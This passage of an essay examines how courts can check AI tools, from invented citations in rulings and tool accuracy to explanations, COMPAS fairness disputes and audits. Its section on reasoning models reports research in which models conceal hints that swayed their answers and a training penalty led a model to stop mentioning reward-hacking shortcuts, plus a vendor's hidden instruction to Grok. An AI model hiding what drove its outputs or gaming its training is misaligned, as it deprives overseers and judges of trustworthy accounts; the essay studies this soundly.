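A Quebec court went further and inferred from fake sources that an arbitrator had delegated his decision. A care home in Montreal had claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health body for places it had kept available. In August 2025, the arbitrator rejected the claim because the home had missed a contractual deadline. The home and its association asked for the award to be annulled, and the Quebec Superior Court annulled it in April 2026 in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026).

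Sookman (2026), a post that reproduces much of the judgment in translation, describes how the court checked each source the arbitrator had relied on. Nobody could find the one scholarly article, the reference numbers of the three court decisions led to unrelated cases, and Quebec's legal publisher confirmed that the one arbitration award did not exist. The health body objected that only an expert could establish whether the arbitrator had used AI. The judge replied that civil cases require only proof on a balance of probabilities, and concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and "abdicated his role in reviewing the result".

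This inference is plausible but not certain. The arbitrator could have reached his own decision and then asked a chatbot for sources to support it, which would have left the same evidence. Real authority was also available, since the Quebec Superior Court notes earlier in the judgment that Quebec's Court of Appeal has enforced a comparable contractual notice period. If the arbitrator had checked his references, he would have discovered the fakes and might then have found a genuine precedent for the same conclusion.

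The court limited its ruling to the case before it. It said the result could be different if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a minor point, or in an ordinary appeal. But the only evidence was false references. If the arbitrator had signed a machine-written award with accurate citations, he would have delegated just as much, and the parties would probably never have known.

### Who finds the errors

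| Ruling | Issued | Who raised the errors | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company tribunal, Mumbai | 28 August 2024 | A suspended director of the firm | After the first appeal failed in September 2025 |
| Judge Neals, New Jersey | 30 June 2025 | The defendants' lawyers | 22 July 2025 |
| Judge Wingate, Mississippi | 20 July 2025 | The defendants | Within three days |
| Arbitrator, Montreal | 8 August 2025 | The care home and its association | In applications of November 2025 |
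| Trial judge, Vijayawada | 19 August 2025 | The defendants | By 26 September 2025 |
| Acting judge, Johannesburg | 24 March 2026 | The father's lawyers | Shortly before the hearing on 12 May 2026 |

In all six cases, the side that had just lost raised the errors. Only that side had a reason to look up every reference. Other rulings with invented sources may well have gone unnoticed because the loser had no lawyer or could not afford to continue. We therefore cannot estimate from these cases how often rulings contain invented sources.

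Opperman observed that fake citations are in one respect more dangerous from a judge than from a lawyer. The other side can look up the cases a lawyer cites before the court decides, but nobody outside the judge's office sees the judge's own research until the ruling is public.

None of the people who exposed these errors had access to the AI system. They used law reports, databases and, in Johannesburg, a librarian. The Quebec court did not establish which tool the arbitrator had used. It said that vendors' trade secrets make bias in AI harder to deal with, but those secrets had no bearing on whether the cited decisions existed. These were failures of checking, and Neals would still have needed someone to look up the quotations even if OpenAI had published everything about ChatGPT.

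### How accurate the tools are

How much checking is worthwhile depends partly on how often the tools are wrong. In October 2025, the evaluation company Vals AI published a test of ChatGPT and three specialised legal research products. Each answered roughly four in five questions accurately, compared with about seven in ten for lawyers working without AI. At that rate, a judge who asked five questions for one ruling could expect about one wrong answer, which might still cite real sources. Newer models are probably more accurate.

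The type of tool also matters. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with a general reasoning model, with a tool that retrieves documents from a legal database, or without AI. Both tools made the students considerably faster and improved much of their work. The general model led to more hallucinations, while students with the retrieval tool made up about as few sources as those without AI. The students wrote and checked their own work, so the experiment did not test what a judge would notice when reading it afterwards.

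The best-known experiments on judging compare models with judges rather than testing how judges review a model's work. In *Judge AI* (2025), the legal scholars Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the ruling under appeal. The judges were swayed by sympathy but not by precedent, while GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, even when prompted to behave more like a human judge. In a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time in a dispute over which state's law applied, compared with 52 percent of the time for human judges.

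On a question like that, a judge who overrode the model would usually be wrong. But the experimenters supplied a short, complete file and a problem with a known answer. A judge in a real case may have a good reason to depart from the model's strict reading, such as discretion that the law grants, so a disagreement does not show which one is wrong.

### The time it takes to check

Checking a draft in full takes a long time, even though each check is easy. Suppose a draft cites 20 cases. At one minute each, a clerk can confirm in 20 minutes that they all exist. Checking that each case supports the draft takes more than three hours if it takes ten minutes to find and read the relevant passage. Brazilian judges have, on average, less than an hour for each ruling, assuming an eight-hour day. Many of their rulings are presumably short and cite little, but a full check would still use up much of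 the time an AI draft saves.

Software can do part of this work by confirming that a reference exists and comparing quotations with the published text. These checks would have exposed most of the errors in the six rulings. Both American judges already had citation-checking tools, and their staff had orders to verify the tools' results because the tools themselves now contain AI. A court could refuse to file a ruling until such a check is complete, so that the check doesn't depend on a busy person remembering to do it.

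Courts also save time by trusting lawyers. The Supreme Court of India noted that judges implicitly trust the precedents lawyers cite, and that having to authenticate every one would cause hardship. A judge who uses a chatbot for research does not save this time, because no lawyer has vouched for the result.

### Omissions and slanted summaries

A draft can pass every citation check and still mislead the judge. Suppose a tenant raises three defences against eviction and the model's summary includes only two. The draft correctly rejects both and cites real precedents. Nothing in it is false, but the judge can discover the third defence only by reading the tenant's submission or remembering the hearing.

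A summary can also mislead through emphasis. "The driver left the scene" and "the driver left the scene to call an ambulance" may both be true, but they suggest different punishments. Opening the system to inspection would hardly help with either problem, because the evidence of the omission is in the case file. A court could learn from tests on many files how often a product leaves things out, but not which fact is missing from a particular summary.

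The parties are better placed than the judge to notice an omission, since they know what they argued. The American Arbitration Association relies on this in a service it launched in November 2025 for low-value construction disputes without witnesses. According to Milo, an AI tool summarises the submissions and the parties check the summary for accuracy. The tool then drafts an award, which a trained human arbitrator reviews and completes. A court could have the parties check an AI summary in the same way without any access to the model. However, it would have to show them a document that judges normally keep to themselves, and the check would work less well for people without lawyers.

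### Reading a draft before deciding

In the Association's service, the human arbitrator starts from a finished draft. This changes the task, because writing reasons is a way of testing a decision. The Quebec Superior Court quotes the province's Court of Appeal as saying that judges often discover a first impression is wrong only when they try to give reasons for it. An arbitrator who starts with fluent reasons already written may never run into the difficulty that would have changed the result.

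Judges have long worked with drafts by clerks, and the Quebec court accepts this practice as long as the decision-maker remains responsible for the text. Milo says he wrote the first draft of an arbitration award as a trainee in 1999. The losing company complained that the arbitrator had delegated his decision. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal rejected the complaint because the parties had agreed to such help and the arbitrator had exercised his own judgment. The arbitrator had told Milo what he thought of the dispute before the drafting began, and he revised the draft substantially afterwards.

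A judge can decide a case first and then ask a language model for a draft. The Shenzhen court requires this order, but Liu Zhuang worries that it may reinforce a mistaken first impression. A judge could reduce that risk by writing down the main reasons for the decision, not just the result, before opening the draft. This takes time, though probably less than writing the whole judgment.

### The vendor's influence on the meaning of words

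Vendors can also influence a ruling through how they train a model, and secrecy matters more here. American judges often have to decide what a word in a statute or contract ordinarily means, and some have begun to ask chatbots. The question in Judge Newsom's first such case was whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. In *Ross v. United States*, three judges of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals disagreed about using ChatGPT. One rejected it as a guide to common knowledge, another was open to courts using such tools if they could solve problems of security and privacy, and the dissenting judge supported his view with ChatGPT's answers.

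In *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) dispute the idea that a model has absorbed how people normally use words because it was trained on an enormous amount of text. They object that this describes only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in text from the internet and other sources. Developers then train it further on selected examples so that it follows instructions and answers politely. A small and unrepresentative group of people writes many of these examples, and other models now produce a growing share. Some users noticed that ChatGPT wrote "delve" far more often than Americans do. Curl and colleagues attribute this to contract workers in Nigeria and Kenya, where the word is more common in formal English.

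A vendor can also steer answers on purpose by training a model on principles it chooses, adding hidden instructions to every conversation, or blocking certain answers. Users discovered in 2025 that xAI had instructed its Grok 3 model to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The company blamed an employee and said it had reversed the change. Curl and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o3-mini for examples of legislation that could inspire a law aimed at large technology companies like OpenAI. The model refused, but it answered the same question about OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

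They fear that a vendor could, in the same way, make a model interpret contracts and statutes in its owner's favour. They do not show that any vendor has done so, and one refusal by one model is weak evidence of a policy. The risk is still worth taking seriously, because a judge would have trouble noticing a small, consistent tilt. A judge can catch an invented case by searching for it, but an answer that leans slightly towards the insurer looks like a reasonable opinion about the word "landscaping", and there is no official answer to compare it with.

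Chatbots differ from law clerks and dictionaries, the two familiar comparisons that make judges' use of them seem harmless. Judges choose and employ their clerks, but the vendor controls the chatbot and can change it at any time. Dictionaries are also private products, but Curl and colleagues argue that judges are likely to defer more to a model, because a dictionary defines a word in general, while a judge can ask a model how the word applies to the facts of the case. They do not object to using models to collect historical sources, which a judge can then read.

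Ending secrecy would solve part of this problem. If vendors had to publish their hidden instructions and filters, and keep a record of changes, someone could find an instruction like Grok's without tricking the model into revealing it. Judges can also ask several companies' models the same question, as Newsom did. That may reveal one vendor's slant, though not one that all of them share. But even a completely open model would have gone through the second stage of training, so its answers would still reflect the choices of the people who trained it as well as ordinary usage.

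## Whether the system's own explanations help the judge

When a court cannot inspect an AI system, it can ask for an explanation of each output. India's draft regulations require systems to provide one in non-technical terms, and language model vendors already include explanations with many answers.

To support a judge's review, an explanation must be faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the output rather than just sounding reasonable. It must also help the judge tell right outputs from wrong ones. Some explanations do only one of these. A full list of a formula's weights is faithful but may not help a judge find mistakes. A language model's argument for a legal conclusion may have little to do with how the model reached it, yet still be useful if the judge can see where the argument goes wrong.

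### Types of explanation

The simplest explanation of a score is a list of the factors and their weights. For a points system like the PSA, this list is the whole system, so anyone can recompute a score from it. The published guide to COMPAS lists the factors but not their weights.

For a more complex system, an analyst can fit a simplified model after the system has produced a score. With a popular method called LIME, the analyst makes many slightly altered copies of a real case, for example with one arrest fewer, runs them through the system, and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. The analyst then presents the factors with the largest weights in that formula as the reasons for the original score. This doesn't require access to the system's internal workings, but the weights describe the system only as far as the formula's scores match the system's.

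Many language models now write out a long reasoning text, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. A user may see this text, a summary of it, or a justification that the model wrote after the answer was fixed. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the reasoning text. A judge who uses one of their products therefore usually can't compare the summary with the original.

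### A score driven by postcode

Suppose a vendor's secret formula adds 40 points if a defendant lives in a certain district and 2 points for each previous arrest. Anyone with 50 points or more counts as high risk. Police patrol the district heavily. To keep the example simple, suppose also that every resident in the vendor's past cases has five arrests and everyone else has one. Residents then score 40 + (5 × 2) = 50, and everyone else scores 2.

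The vendor now fits a simpler formula to explain the scores, using only criminal records. The best fit is:

score = 12 × (number of arrests) − 10

This gives a score of 50 for five arrests and 2 for one, so it reproduces every past score exactly. The judge reads in the report that a defendant is high risk because of his five arrests, each of which added 12 points.

Suppose a system's report gives a defendant a risk score of 50 and cites five arrests as the reason. The judge checks the police record and finds the five arrests. The reason is also sensible, since people with many arrests are more likely to be arrested again. Nothing in the file contradicts the explanation, but the arrests added only 10 points to the score, and the defendant's address added the other 40. After confirming the arrests, the judge may trust the score more than if the report had given no reason.

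An explanation can mislead even if the vendor didn't intend it to. When two facts nearly always occur together, a fitting method can attribute the result to either one.

The false explanation can be exposed by a case that breaks the pattern, such as a man with five arrests who lives elsewhere. The real formula gives him 10 points and the substitute gives him 50. A judge could find this out by changing the address, but only if she can query the system and not just see the report. Publishing the formula would also reveal the 40 points. An opaque system would have no readable formula to publish, but changing the address would still work.

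### What reasoning models leave out

Researchers can measure the faithfulness of a language model's reasoning by asking the model a multiple-choice question, then repeating it with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the answer changes to B, the hint presumably caused the change, so they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint, as a faithful account should.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether AI models acknowledge the hints that influence their answers. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Explanations that omitted the hints were longer than those that acknowledged them, so a judge should not assume that a detailed explanation is candid.

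Young repeated the test on 12 newer models with published parameters, using 498 questions. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on how the developer had trained the model than on its size. The exact rates are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same texts gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

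Disclosure also varies with the kind of influence. Across the 12 models, the reasoning acknowledged an appeal to authority, like the professor's opinion, 53.9 percent of the time. A judge can easily give the model such a hint by mentioning an inclination to refuse bail before asking for an analysis. In Shenzhen, the model presumably always receives a hint, because it drafts reasons for a decision the judge has already reached.

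A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), compares models' reasoning text with the answers users see. It covers 10,506 responses in which a model chose the wrong option that a hint had suggested. In 55.4 percent of them, the reasoning text mentioned the hint but the answer did not. Both mentioned it in 32.4 percent, and neither did in 11.8 percent. The most extreme case was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which mentioned the hint in 93 percent of its reasoning texts but in none of its 819 answers.

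Young counted keywords such as "professor" or "source", which is a crude method because a text can contain the word "professor" without revealing that the professor's opinion decided the answer. Reasoning texts are also much longer than answers, so a keyword is more likely to appear in them, and the true gap may be smaller.

Still, the result suggests that keeping the reasoning secret withholds useful information. Someone who could read the full reasoning would have found a mention of the hint in about 88 percent of these cases, compared with about 33 percent for someone who read only the answer. The paper did not test vendors' summaries, which could mention the hint at any rate between those two.

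Even the full text of a model's reasoning is better evidence that a factor influenced the model than that it did not. A judge has good grounds for suspicion if the reasoning behind a bail analysis dwells on the defendant's nationality, but learns little if the reasoning never mentions it.

### Training a model to sound acceptable

Developers can make reasoning less faithful by penalising what it contains. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident. A penalty meant to discourage shortcuts (ways of earning a high mark without doing the task as intended) also affected the model's written reasoning. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

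*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) includes more of Google's safety report. In a run with a penalty on the model's reasoning, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more common. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The penalized run was small and not part of any product.

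Courts could create similar pressure without meaning to. If they rejected tools whose explanations mentioned postcodes or nationality, vendors might train their models until the explanations no longer mentioned them. Those factors could still influence the models' outputs. Google did not test this, but the possibility is a reason not to judge a tool by how proper its explanations sound.

### Do people catch more errors?

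A faithful explanation still has to help the judge find mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this on members of the public, using New York apartment prices. Across four experiments with 3,800 people, everyone who had a model's help saw essentially the same price predictions from a simple linear formula, which used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some could also see the formula's weights.

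People who saw the two-factor formula were better at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it. But they were no better at correcting its mistakes. One invented apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see this amount stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. A repeat of the experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

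Too much information seems to have caused the difference, which almost vanished when the researchers added a note saying that the apartment was unusual. People who could see the formula also corrected it better in an experiment where everyone had estimated the prices before seeing the model. A court could do both by having judges record their own view first and having the tool flag defendants unlike those in its training data. A vendor could add this flag without revealing the formula.

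Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations of individual answers on 1,626 people. The tasks were to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, and to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89 percent of the time. Accuracy was 88 percent when LIME, an explanation method, also highlighted the words behind the answer.

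Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, they raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. A judge affected in this way would override fewer correct outputs but also catch fewer errors. On the book reviews, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong, possibly because its mistakes there were easier to notice.

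A newer experiment partly corrects this picture. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people law school admission questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, 60 percent of which were right. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its answer rejected it and found the right one 27.5 percent of the time. With an explanation written by the model, they did so 47.5 percent of the time. They also accepted more of the correct answers, and their overall accuracy was 72.5 percent, compared with 48.5 percent without explanations and 60 percent for the AI alone.

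The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles. In one of their studies, people became more confident after reading an explanation but no more accurate. The difference is probably because readers can check each step of a verbal argument against the question on the page, which is harder with an abstract pattern. Explanations may therefore help judges more with legal analysis than with risk scores. But each group had only 20 people, and even those who read the model's explanations left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

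An explanation of a legal argument can be useful without being faithful. If the cited statute does protect the tenant, it matters less what led the model to it. A risk score is different, because the judge can't test the prediction and relies on the explanation to know what went into it. Faithfulness also matters in legal work when the law leaves a choice. A model may be able to write equally sound reasons for a sentence of two years or four, and an influence that the text never mentions may decide which version the judge reads.

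### Arguments for and against an answer

Palod and colleagues compared several formats using AI answers that participants could hardly check for themselves. They showed 125 high school graduates answers to difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and asked whether each answer was correct. Half of the answers were wrong.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
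|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The paper concludes that reasoning texts persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Its figures don't quite support this, because people who read the full reasoning accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. The conclusion fits the one-sided argument better. Showing both sides gave the lowest rate of accepted errors, but with 25 people in each group, the seven-point difference could be due to chance.

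Participants also rated how much each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They gave the best ratings to the one-sided argument, which a different model had written afterwards, and the worst to the AI's own reasoning text. A judge's sense of understanding a system is therefore poor evidence that the explanation is true.

A court could ask the tool for arguments on both sides, such as the best case for the losing party, without access to the system's inner workings. It could also ask for sources. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations made people rely more on answers, whether right or wrong, while sources they could check made them rely less on wrong ones.

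### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, people should use models they can understand instead of explaining complex ones afterwards. An explanation fitted afterwards must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the original model, the court could use the explanation and discard the model. The person relying on the explanation doesn't know which cases it gets wrong.

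Rudin also disputed that readable models are less accurate. She argued that simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones when the records consist of a few meaningful facts. In her example, three rules that a judge could apply without a computer predicted arrest about as accurately as COMPAS. The rules predicted an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three.

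For risk scores, the evidence mostly supports her. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe mixed results on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods, and suggest that court data may contain too few facts about each person for complex methods to exploit. A court therefore loses little accuracy by insisting on a formula it can read. The judge would then see the real weights, so the false postcode explanation would have no purpose.

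The reply to Rudin is that some tasks need complex models. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that machine learning brings its largest gains with audio, video and text. A table of points cannot transcribe a hearing or translate or draft a judgment, so a court that wants these services has to accept an opaque model.

For narrow legal calculations, a partial explanation may be possible. Young mentions a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model turns a question into a short computer program, which then computes the answer. A court could use this to work out whether a claim was filed too late, and a clerk could check the dates and the rule in the program. The program would show exactly how the answer was calculated, but not why the model chose that rule. The method also doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning.

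A readable model is not enough to make human review effective. The apartment formula was simple, yet seeing it made people worse at correcting a large mistake. Similarly, most judges in the mid-Atlantic city made predictions worse by overriding a tool whose formula they knew.

The better reason to publish a formula may be that other people can study it. A researcher who found that the formula gives 40 points for living in one district could report this once, and every later judge and defendant would know.

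### Comprehensible but false

The postcode explanation would probably pass a legal test of comprehensibility because it gives a factor and its weight in ordinary words, which is most of what India's draft requires. A defendant with a right to an explanation might receive the same one and be no better able than the judge to tell that it is misleading.

A stricter rule would make the vendor show that its explanations are true. If a report attributes 12 points to each arrest, removing one arrest should lower the score by 12, and changing the address should not affect it. In the example, removing an arrest lowers the score by 2 and changing the address lowers it by 40. A judge who receives only the finished report cannot discover this, because it requires running the system on altered cases.

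## What outside tests and inside access can show

Judges depend on researchers, auditors and court administrators to find errors that no single case reveals. How much these groups can find depends on their level of access, which ranges from seeing only outputs to owning the system, and on how many cases they can test.

### What public records revealed about COMPAS

The best-known test of a risk score used only its outputs and public records. In 2016, Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. For their article *Machine Bias*, they matched the scores with the county's criminal records to see who was charged with a new crime within two years. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

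| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Low score among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to have received a low score.

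Northpointe replied that these were the wrong figures to compare. A judge who receives a score does not yet know who will reoffend, so the company compared how often Black and white people with the same rating reoffended. About six in ten people with a medium or high rating did so in both groups, so the rating meant roughly the same thing for each.

ProPublica published its data, so others could check its work too. In 2019, the economist Matias Barenstein found that the journalists had kept too many reoffenders in the sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36 to 45 percent. This mistake inflated the figures Northpointe relied on but hardly changed the error rates ProPublica had emphasised. A confidential auditor could have made the same mistake, and nobody outside could have noticed it.

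### Why the fairness measures conflict

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova soon showed why both sides' figures could be right. Take a group of N people and a tool that flags some of them as likely to reoffend:

- *p* is the share of the group who reoffend.
- *t* is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags.
- *v* is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

The tool correctly flags Npt people. They make up a share *v* of everyone it flags, so it must flag Npt/v people in total and be wrong about Npt(1 − v)/v of them. Dividing this by the N(1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives:

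share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

If *t* and *v* are the same for two groups but *p* differs, the share of non-reoffenders who are wrongly flagged must differ too. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and 500 reoffend in the first and 400 in the second. In both groups, the tool flags 60 percent of the reoffenders, and 60 percent of the people it flags reoffend. In the first group, it correctly flags 300 people and wrongly flags 200 of the 500 who do not reoffend, or 40 percent. In the second, it correctly flags 240 and wrongly flags 160 of the 600 who do not reoffend, or about 27 percent.

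The conflict disappears only if nobody is wrongly flagged or both groups reoffend at the same rate. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that can take a range of values.

Publishing the COMPAS formula would therefore not have ended the dispute. A vendor could equalise the shares of Black and white defendants wrongly flagged by setting a higher threshold for Black defendants, but a high rating would then indicate a different level of risk for each race, and American courts might well forbid it. Leaving race out does not avoid the problem. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white ones, so a score that counts youth as a risk affects the two groups differently. Ignoring sex can also be unfair, because treating women like men may overstate the women's risk.

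Someone with authority over the whole system has to decide which kind of error matters more, and needs the error rates for each group to do so. A judge cannot make that decision by reviewing scores one at a time.

### Reconstructing a secret formula

In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid used ProPublica's data to test whether the secret COMPAS formula gave courts anything they could not get elsewhere. Their own formula, which used only a person's age and number of previous convictions, predicted correctly in about 67 percent of cases, compared with about 65 percent for COMPAS. A more complex method did no better.

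This is a strong result for a court choosing a tool, because it suggests that a public formula could replace the secret one without losing accuracy, but it does not reveal how COMPAS works. Two tools that are each right 65 percent of the time can give different predictions for as many as 70 percent of defendants, if they are wrong about different people. So a defendant who learns that a simpler formula is equally accurate still doesn't know what raised his own score.

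Dressel and Farid also wrote that COMPAS draws on up to 137 facts about a person. The vendor replied that the risk score uses only six inputs, and that most of the questionnaire concerns needs such as treatment. Outsiders had been unable to establish even how many inputs the score used.

Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to recover part of the formula. They looked at the lowest score people received at each age, reasoning that this was close to what age alone contributed. These scores followed a curve, although the company had described the effect of age as a straight line. After subtracting the curve, they found that the remaining score did not necessarily depend on race except through criminal history.

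This contradicts part of ProPublica's analysis, which assumed a simpler effect of age. It also makes unequal error rates weaker evidence of racial bias in the design. Rudin and her co-authors showed that a model using only age would be as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

The researchers also found many people with long criminal records and low scores, which may point to mistakes in the data. A judge could catch such a mistake in a single file. The researchers lacked many of the answers that went into the scores, so they could offer the age curve only as a hypothesis. Northpointe could have confirmed or refuted it by publishing one line of its formula. Reconstruction can show that a vendor's description is probably wrong, but it takes years of expert work, far longer than checking a disclosed formula would.

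### How many cases a test needs

ProPublica had thousands of cases. A single judge or a small court has far fewer, which limits what it can learn even from complete records. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 20 percent of one group and 30 percent of another. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference ("power") and accept a 5 percent risk of seeing one where none exists ("significance"). The number of cases needed in each group is then roughly:

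n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7] / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance and power. The terms in square brackets measure how much each rate varies by chance, and the difference between the rates is squared, so small gaps need far more cases:

| Error rates in the two groups | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | about 80 |
| 20% and 30% | about 290 |
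| 20% and 25% | about 1,090 |
| 20% and 22% | about 6,500 |

A test of wrongful flags can use only people who did not reoffend. If 40 percent of people reoffend, the court needs about 480 people in each group to find 290 who did not. A judge who sentences 200 people a year, 40 of them women, would need twelve years to sentence 480 women, and another two years to see whether the last of them reoffended. By then, the court would probably have replaced the tool.

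Small samples also make published studies less reliable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of nine sentencing tools in which predictive validity ranged from 0.42 (worse than random guessing) to 0.82. In studies with more than 500 people, it ranged only from 0.57 to 0.75, so many of the best and worst results may be partly due to chance.

Some common measures are also of little use to a judge. If fewer than 5 percent of people reoffend, a tool that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95 percent of the time. A judge would learn more from calibration, which shows whether people with an estimated risk of 10 percent reoffend about 10 percent of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that very few validation studies measure it, although anyone with the estimated risks and the later outcomes can calculate it without seeing the tool's formula.

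Rare failures take many tests to detect. If a system fails once in 1,000 uses, the chance that n tests all succeed is 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent at about 3,000 tests, so a court needs that many for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. If it sees none, it can be fairly confident that the true failure rate is below one in 1,000. At a rate just under that, a system used in 600,000 cases, like the one in Shenzhen, could still fail almost 600 times.

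The calculation is also valid only if the tests resemble real use. Testing a tool on three thousand ordinary rent disputes would provide little evidence of how it handles a murder trial.

### Asking the system questions

A court that can enter its own cases can test the system without waiting for outcomes. A tester can copy a file, change one fact and compare the two outputs. If the files differ only in the defendant's address, any difference between the outputs must come from the address or from chance. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the tester should run each version several times.

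Suppose a court tests 200 such pairs on a tool that recommends release or detention, and the recommendation changes in 14 of them. In 12 of those 14, the tool recommends detention only for the defendant from the poorer district, and in the other two it does the reverse. If the address had no effect, both kinds of change would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur in about 1.3 percent of tests.

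Here, 200 pairs are enough to reveal a net shift of 5 percentage points. A researcher comparing different defendants, as ProPublica had to, would need about 1,090 people in each group to detect a difference between rates of 20 and 25 percent. Pairing takes fewer cases because everything else about the two cases is the same.

This method would expose the false postcode explanation. However, it can show that a fact affects the score without showing whether it should. A higher score for a younger defendant, for example, may be a sound prediction. Some altered files also make no sense, such as one that describes a man but still mentions his pregnancy. In others, a fact the tester left unchanged may reveal the original one, as when the new address is in a wealthy district but the file still names a school in the old district.

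The tester must also work out which facts to test. With 20 facts that can each be true or false, there are 190 possible pairs of facts and more than a million combinations. A tool that treats both young people and foreign citizens fairly could still treat young foreign citizens badly, and a tester who changes one fact at a time may miss this.

A court can test a summary tool on its closed cases. Staff could give the tool 300 finished files and check whether each summary includes every defence the judgment dealt with. If 60 summaries omit at least one, the tool's true omission rate on files of this kind is probably between about 15 and 25 percent. With separate rates for different types of case, a judge would know when to read the whole file.

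Tests on closed cases can also make a tool look better than it is. If a language model was trained on the published judgment, it may identify the arguments that mattered from that training instead of from the case file. Unpublished cases avoid this problem but often contain private information, and a court that sends them to a vendor may lose control of that information.

### When the vendor changes the model

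A court's test results apply only to the version of the system it tested. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether the same numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84 to 51 percent, although both versions had the same product name. These models are now old and the task is rarely relevant to judges' work, but vendors still replace models and change their instructions.

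To protect itself against changes to the system, a court can require the vendor to keep a fixed version available and give notice before changing it. The court can also keep a private set of test files and rerun them at intervals, which works even if the vendor gives no notice. A set of about 300 files would probably reveal a rise in omissions from 20 to 30 percent, but not one from 20 to 22 percent. However, a fixed version does not benefit from later improvements, and its knowledge of the law becomes outdated.

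If a vendor adjusts the weights in a risk score or a county moves the threshold for "high risk", an earlier validation study no longer describes the scores judges receive. The court then has to collect outcomes again, which takes years.

### Are outside tests enough?

Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors cannot audit a system properly only by querying it. They can try only a tiny share of possible inputs. When they find a failure, they cannot tell what caused it, so they cannot tell whether the developer's repair fixed the cause or only the example they reported.

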